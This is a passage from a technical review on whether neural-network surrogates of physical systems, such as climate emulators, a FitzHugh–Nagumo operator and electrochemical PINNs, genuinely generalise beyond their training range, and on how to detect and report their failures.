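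A real network also receives temperature and could learn to convert between the two kinds of humidity, but it would then have to extrapolate an exponential curve, which ordinary networks do poorly. The outputs also need rescaling because, at the same relative humidity, the warmer air contains about a quarter more vapour, which releases more heat when it condenses. The 2020 study therefore divided the predicted heating and drying by a measure of the energy entering the air from the surface. It trained the networks on a reference climate and tested them on the deep tropics of a climate 4 °C warmer, where the fewest conditions have counterparts in the training data.

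*Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021) generalised this idea into a method that transforms inputs and outputs so that their distributions shift as little as possible between climates. The method uses relative humidity and replaces temperature with the buoyancy of a rising plume of air. This can turn an apparent extrapolation into interpolation, just as the change of units made two flows at the same Reynolds number equivalent. The user supplies knowledge of how moist air behaves instead of training examples from a warmer climate.

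Keeping the inputs in their training range is not enough if the relationship between inputs and outputs changes. For example, water vapour's greenhouse effect depends on how much vapour the air contains. A network that predicted this effect from relative humidity alone would give the same result for air at 27 °C and 31 °C with the same relative humidity, although the warmer air contains more vapour. *CERA* (2025), which tests a newer method for generalising to a climate 4 °C warmer, leaves out radiative heating because it is unclear whether the inputs that suit moist processes would also suit radiation.

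## What a claim of generalisation across environments can assert

An emulator's accuracy in a climate 4 °C warmer means little unless we know what information about that climate its builders gave it. The same is true of every result so far, because researchers use the word "generalisation" whether the model received a single starting state or the target's full equation. The table sorts claims by what information about the target the model received.

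| What the model received about the target | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Only a starting state | The target follows dynamics the model already had | Any change the starting state doesn't reveal |
| Parameter values | The learned effect of the parameter holds at that distance, in that direction | Other directions and larger distances |
| A short observation | The model can work out the target's dynamics from data | Regimes missing from the observation |
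| Trajectories for adaptation | The target lies in or near the learned family | Whether the model could have managed without them |
| The equations | The model can solve them at the target | Whether they describe the real system |

Many models receive several of these at once, and the result should be interpreted in light of the most informative one. Success with only a starting state can also come from a favourable implicit bias, as in the reservoir computer that found the second Duffing valley. Such success is evidence of how well the method suits similar systems, but not of how well it predicts unseen basins in general.

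### A FitzHugh–Nagumo surrogate outside its training range

In *Fast Surrogate Modeling of Excitable and Oscillatory FitzHugh-Nagumo Dynamics*, Franck and Li trained a Fourier neural operator on 6,400 simulated runs and gave it the parameter values as an input. The equations describe a voltage u, called the activator, and a slower recovery variable v, called the inhibitor:

∂u/∂t = D_u ∇²u + u − u³/3 − v
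∂v/∂t = D_v ∇²v + (u + a − bv)/τ

D_u and D_v are diffusion coefficients, and τ sets how slowly v responds. The table gives the mean relative errors inside the training range and at four settings outside it.

| Setting | Training range | Error in u | Error in v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the range | | 0.067% | 0.080% |
| D_u = 0.005, D_v = 0.002 | 0.01–0.1 and 0.005–0.05 | 0.71% | 0.81% |
| D_u = 0.15, D_v = 0.08 | 0.01–0.1 and 0.005–0.05 | 3.40% | 1.64% |
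| τ = 30 | 1–20 | 0.053% | 0.107% |
| b = 0.05 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.036% | 0.036% |

Franck and Li conclude that the network extrapolates accurately in τ and b, and fails mainly on diffusion. But the errors they report seem to be measured after a single step of 0.01 time units, since those inside the training range equal the paper's single-step results. Over such a short step, τ and b have little effect. Changing τ from 20 to 30 alters v by 0.01 × (1/20 − 1/30) × (u + a − bv), which is roughly 0.03% of v if v is half as large as u. A network that treated τ = 30 as τ = 20 would therefore have looked about as accurate.

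Diffusion has a larger effect. Raising D_u from 0.10 to 0.15 reduces the amplitude of the longest wave that fits in the domain by an extra 2% per step, and that of shorter waves by more. A network that ignored any increase beyond its training range would therefore produce much the same pattern of errors as the one in the table. The contrast between the parameters may reflect how much each one affects a single step rather than how well the network extrapolates it.

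Franck and Li attribute the diffusion errors to sharp gradients, which the operator cannot represent because it discards high spatial frequencies. This could explain the errors at low diffusion, but not the larger ones at high diffusion, where the fields are smoother.

By the paper's own criteria, no test crossed a bifurcation. When b is below 1, the spatially uniform system has a single resting point u*, and it oscillates if

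u*² + b/τ < 1

Raising τ or lowering b makes the left side smaller, so both tests moved further into the oscillatory regime. The diffusion coefficients do not appear in the condition. They could still allow lasting spatial patterns, but on this domain all spatial differences die out once D_u exceeds 1/(4π²), or about 0.025. At D_u = 0.15 the system therefore settles into the same uniform oscillation as in most of the training range, so the 51-fold increase in error happened without any change in the kind of long-term behaviour. This argument doesn't cover the low-diffusion test, but one short step could not have revealed a new attractor there.

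A harder test would have raised b towards 1 or moved a away from zero, since either change brings the resting point closer to stability. Franck and Li trained a second network for the excitable regime, where the voltage rests until a stimulus triggers a pulse. All its training runs began with a stimulus strong enough to trigger a pulse, yet it correctly predicted that weaker ones die away, and its threshold matched the solver's. The second network therefore generalised to new starting states, but neither network had to predict the other's regime.

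### A claim limited to new initial conditions

Nguyen and Sandfeld (2026), in *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics*, claim much less. They changed only the initial conditions, keeping the equation and its parameters fixed, and explicitly do not claim generalisation to other parameter ranges, equations or geometries. Their model, a U-Net (an image-processing network built from local filters), takes seven frames of the target run and predicts the next 100 steps.

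One U-Net was trained on simulations crowded with dislocations, which are line defects in crystals, and then predicted how a few separate lines and loops spread. Another was trained on simulations of a chemical pattern (the Gray–Scott system) that grew from random disturbances. Its root mean squared error was 0.028 on similar runs, 0.040 on runs that began with lines, and 0.043 on runs that began with blobs. A vision transformer trained on the same data had errors of 67 on the line runs and 206 on the blob runs, but it also failed on runs similar to its training data.

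Nguyen and Sandfeld take the dislocation result as a strong sign that the network learned the dynamics instead of memorising textures. This is plausible, because the motion at each point depends mainly on its surroundings, and a crowded simulation contains many examples of such local motion. The dislocation test is still the easiest of the six kinds described at the start. They had the data for a harder test, since they simulated the Gray–Scott system at four parameter settings, but they trained a separate network for each setting.

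Even in this careful study, the network received some information about the target. Nguyen and Sandfeld rescaled each run using its smallest and largest values over all time steps, including those the network had to predict. If a field peaks late in the run, the rescaled early frames reveal how high the peak will be. A user with only seven frames can't compute this scaling.

### Error against distance from the training range

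Fernández-García, Modestino and Maldonado (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors*, measured how a neural network's error changes outside its training range. The network predicts the concentration of a substance flowing between two electrodes. It learned from the governing equations alone, at settings drawn from the full range of five parameters. At 1,000 random settings inside that range, its mean relative error against a conventional solver was 1.0%.

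They then sampled one parameter at a time above its maximum, up to a distance of twice the width of its training range:

| Parameter outside its range | Mean error, relative to inside the range |
|---|---|
| Overpotential (the voltage that drives the reaction) | 27.7 times |
| Flow velocity | 2.34 times |
| Diffusivity | 2.34 times |
| Inlet concentration | 1.31 times |
| Temperature | 1.16 times |

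The reaction rate depends exponentially on the overpotential. At 300 K, the exponential factor is about 330 at the top of the training range (0.3 V) and about 36 million at 0.9 V. Equal distances, measured in widths of the training range, can therefore correspond to very different changes in the physics.

Each average covers all values from the edge of the range to the stated distance, so the error at the far end is probably higher. Testing one parameter at a time also misses combinations. Inside the range, settings with all five parameters near their limits had 3.15 times the usual error. This was higher than the network's error when any single parameter except the overpotential was outside the range.

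This network learned from equations, but only at parameter values inside the training range. Outside that range, its only information about the target was the new parameter values. The extrapolation results therefore support a claim about generalising from parameter values alone, and show little about what a physics-informed network could do if training also enforced the equations at the target.

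### How claims become overstated

**Interpolation can be mistaken for extrapolation.** The review *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) defines interpolation as prediction inside the convex hull of the training settings, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. For Fourier neural operators, it gives typical errors of 1–2% inside the hull and 10–20% outside.

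This definition is stricter than checking each parameter separately. If the training settings are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the target (0.9, 0.9) lies outside the hull, although both values are within their ranges. But the hull does not show where regimes change. For x' = px − x³, the hull of the training values p = −1 and p = 1 contains the bifurcation at p = 0. Conversely, some of the Lotka–Volterra targets described earlier lay outside the hull but were the same system in different units.

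A title can also mislead. Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, trained a model to predict how fast an instability grows in two fusion devices, Alcator C-Mod and SPARC. The subtitle is "Alcator C-Mod to SPARC", but the training data for the main results included 8,734 simulated SPARC scenarios. The model's low error on other simulated SPARC scenarios is therefore not evidence that a model can transfer from one machine to the other. The paper treats that question separately.

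**An average error can hide a failure in one parameter direction.** The FitzHugh–Nagumo operator's activator error averages about 1% over the four settings outside the range, but the error at each setting is far from that average. Errors inside the range did not predict this failure either. The activator error there was only weakly correlated with D_u (0.14), and the strongest correlation was between τ and the inhibitor error (−0.36). In *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation* (2026), all the large errors came from extrapolation, and the worst was 15.6 times the model's mean error.

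**Short forecasts can miss a wrong attractor.** Suppose the true system is x' = 0.01x − x³ and the surrogate has learned x' = −0.01x − x³. Starting from x = 0.05, the two differ by only 2% after one time unit, but the true system eventually settles at 0.1 and the surrogate at 0. A surrogate is most likely to have the wrong attractor near a bifurcation, where motion is also slowest and the error therefore takes longest to show up.

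The longest forecasts of the oscillatory FitzHugh–Nagumo system covered 0.5 time units, but one oscillation takes at least six, so they cannot show whether the network completes the cycle. Long-run statistics can show this if researchers compare them with the right reference. *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (2026) found that one model's forecasts covered too narrow a part of the attractor of a turbulent flow. But the reference states had gone through the same kind of compression as the forecasts, so the comparison would miss any distortion the compression caused.

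**Builders can use target data to choose a model.** Suppose 20 networks predict stable points between 1.8 and 2.3 at p = 4, where the true value is 2. If the builders report only the network closest to 2, the error will be tiny, but that network may have been right by luck and could be far off at p = 5. Rao and colleagues avoided this problem with their blind test.

Milder forms are common. Nguyen and Sandfeld used the same ten held-out runs per data set to select the final model and to test it on familiar initial conditions. Fernández-García and colleagues needed no solver data for training, but they chose the network's size and the weights of its loss terms partly by comparing its predictions with the solver's. Either choice could make the errors inside the training distribution look slightly too low.

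### Detecting failure without target data

A check for unreliable forecasts that uses only the training data and the trained model can show that a target is unfamiliar, but not whether the extrapolation is correct. In the earlier example, x' = px − x³ and its rival fit the data equally well, so no such check can tell which is true at p = 4.

The usual way to check whether the data determine a model's answer is to train a deep ensemble, which is several copies of a network started from different random weights. The copies' predictions should agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. *Continually learning neural-operator surrogate for three-dimensional airborne electromagnetic Bayesian inversion* (2026) describes a working version with five copies that warns the user when their disagreement exceeds the 95th percentile of its values on familiar data. This threshold fixes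 the rate of false alarms at about 5%, but it does not fix the rate of missed failures.

Uncertainty estimates can sometimes indicate where a model forecasts poorly. In *UP-dROM* (2025), which models unsteady flows, high uncertainty coincided with poor forecasts. Uncertainty also grew with distance from the training parameters, faster in some directions than others.

An ensemble's uncertainty band can be too narrow when its members share a bias. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained ten copies of a network on 85 simulated crashes of a bumper beam and tested them on five more. The band, two standard deviations either side of the mean, should contain the true displacement about 95% of the time, but it did so only 42% of the time on average, and 5% in one crash. Nine of the ten copies shared a bias that gave them almost the same error,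 between 2.45% and 2.50%, so the band was narrow and often missed the true displacement.

The five crashes came from the same sampling plan as the training runs, so the ensemble was overconfident even without deliberate extrapolation. Chavare also tested dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to produce a range of predictions. Its band always contained the true value, but it was almost twice as wide as the ensemble's, and the network's error was higher (4.5% instead of 2.9%). Five runs at one point on the beam are too few to recommend dropout for unseen regimes.

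Further from the training data, an ensemble's uncertainty can even fall when it should rise. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) tested models of the forces between carbon atoms and found that uncertainty fell under extreme compression in every type of ensemble. *Biased Dreams* (2026) found a related problem in models that simulate an environment for a learning agent. Long forecasts drifted towards states that were well represented in the training data, so the ensemble's disagreement could shrink while the true error grew. A surrogate whose forecasts of an unfamiliar regime drift back towards its training attractor could show low uncertainty for the same reason.

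Putting probabilities on a network's weights does not remove a shared bias. In *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design*, Singh, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out that more data reduce uncertainty about the weights, but errors caused by the architecture can remain. Solutions alone generally can't separate this uncertainty from those errors, so the researchers also use the governing equation.

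Their method estimates the error from the residual by solving a linear approximation of the equation. We can do the same for the resting point of x' = 4x − x³. Suppose a surrogate predicts 1.79 instead of 2:

residual: 4(1.79) − 1.79³ = 1.42
slope: 4 − 3(1.79)² = −5.61
estimated error: 1.42/5.61 = 0.25

Adding 0.25 gives 2.04, so the check detects the failure and corrects most of it without any target data. But a surrogate that predicted the unstable resting point at 0 would pass the check, as in the Allen–Cahn example.

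Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, tested whether residuals could flag bad predictions of steady air flow around wings. When a prediction from the worst tenth was compared with one from the rest, the worse prediction had the larger residual 87% of the time. For a simpler model at wing angles outside its training range, however, the rank correlation between residual and error was only 0.31, and it rose to 0.75 after they added a learned correction to the predictions.

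The residual is also an imperfect measure of error. On the coarse grid that Jabbary and Ghanavati used, even the reference solution has a residual above zero, and some errors don't change the residual. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found more generally in *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* that a low residual can be a poor guide to accuracy in ill-conditioned systems, where very different fields almost satisfy the same equation.

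For forecasts over time, *ANCHOR* (2025) compares the surrogate's rate of change with the equation's at each step. The size of the difference is only meaningful relative to a scale. In the example with the wrong attractor, the difference at x = 0.05 is only 0.001, but that is more than twice the true rate of change there.

Another approach, conformal prediction, widens the uncertainty band until it covers a chosen share of a set of test cases. This guarantees the same coverage on average for new cases from the same distribution, but not for a new regime. Jabbary and Ghanavati aimed for 90% coverage and got 90 to 94% on flow conditions outside the training range, which they rightly present as an observation, not a guarantee.

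### What a well-supported claim reports

A reader can judge a claim of generalisation if the paper states:

- everything the model received about the target, including scaling constants, and any choices its builders made after seeing target results;
- the training range and target value of each parameter, and whether a bifurcation lies between them;
- the error in each direction at specific distances, with the worst cases and the spread over repeated training runs;
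- the length of the forecast compared with the system's slowest important motion, and whether long runs reach the right attractor;
- the error of a model that ignores the change and uses the nearest training value instead.

The last item is rare but takes little effort, and it would have shown how little the FitzHugh–Nagumo tests of τ and b could reveal. If the model estimates its own uncertainty, the estimate should concern what the user needs to know. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026) suggests quantities such as the probability that the system enters a given region, or the time it takes to settle.

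A claim in this form for the FitzHugh–Nagumo operator might be that, given the current state and the correct parameter values, it predicts the activator one step (0.01 time units) ahead with an error of 0.05% at τ = 30 and 3.4% at D_u = 0.15 and D_v = 0.08. The error at τ = 30 is no better than one would expect from a model that ignored the change. Nobody has tested the operator over a full oscillation or outside the oscillatory regime.
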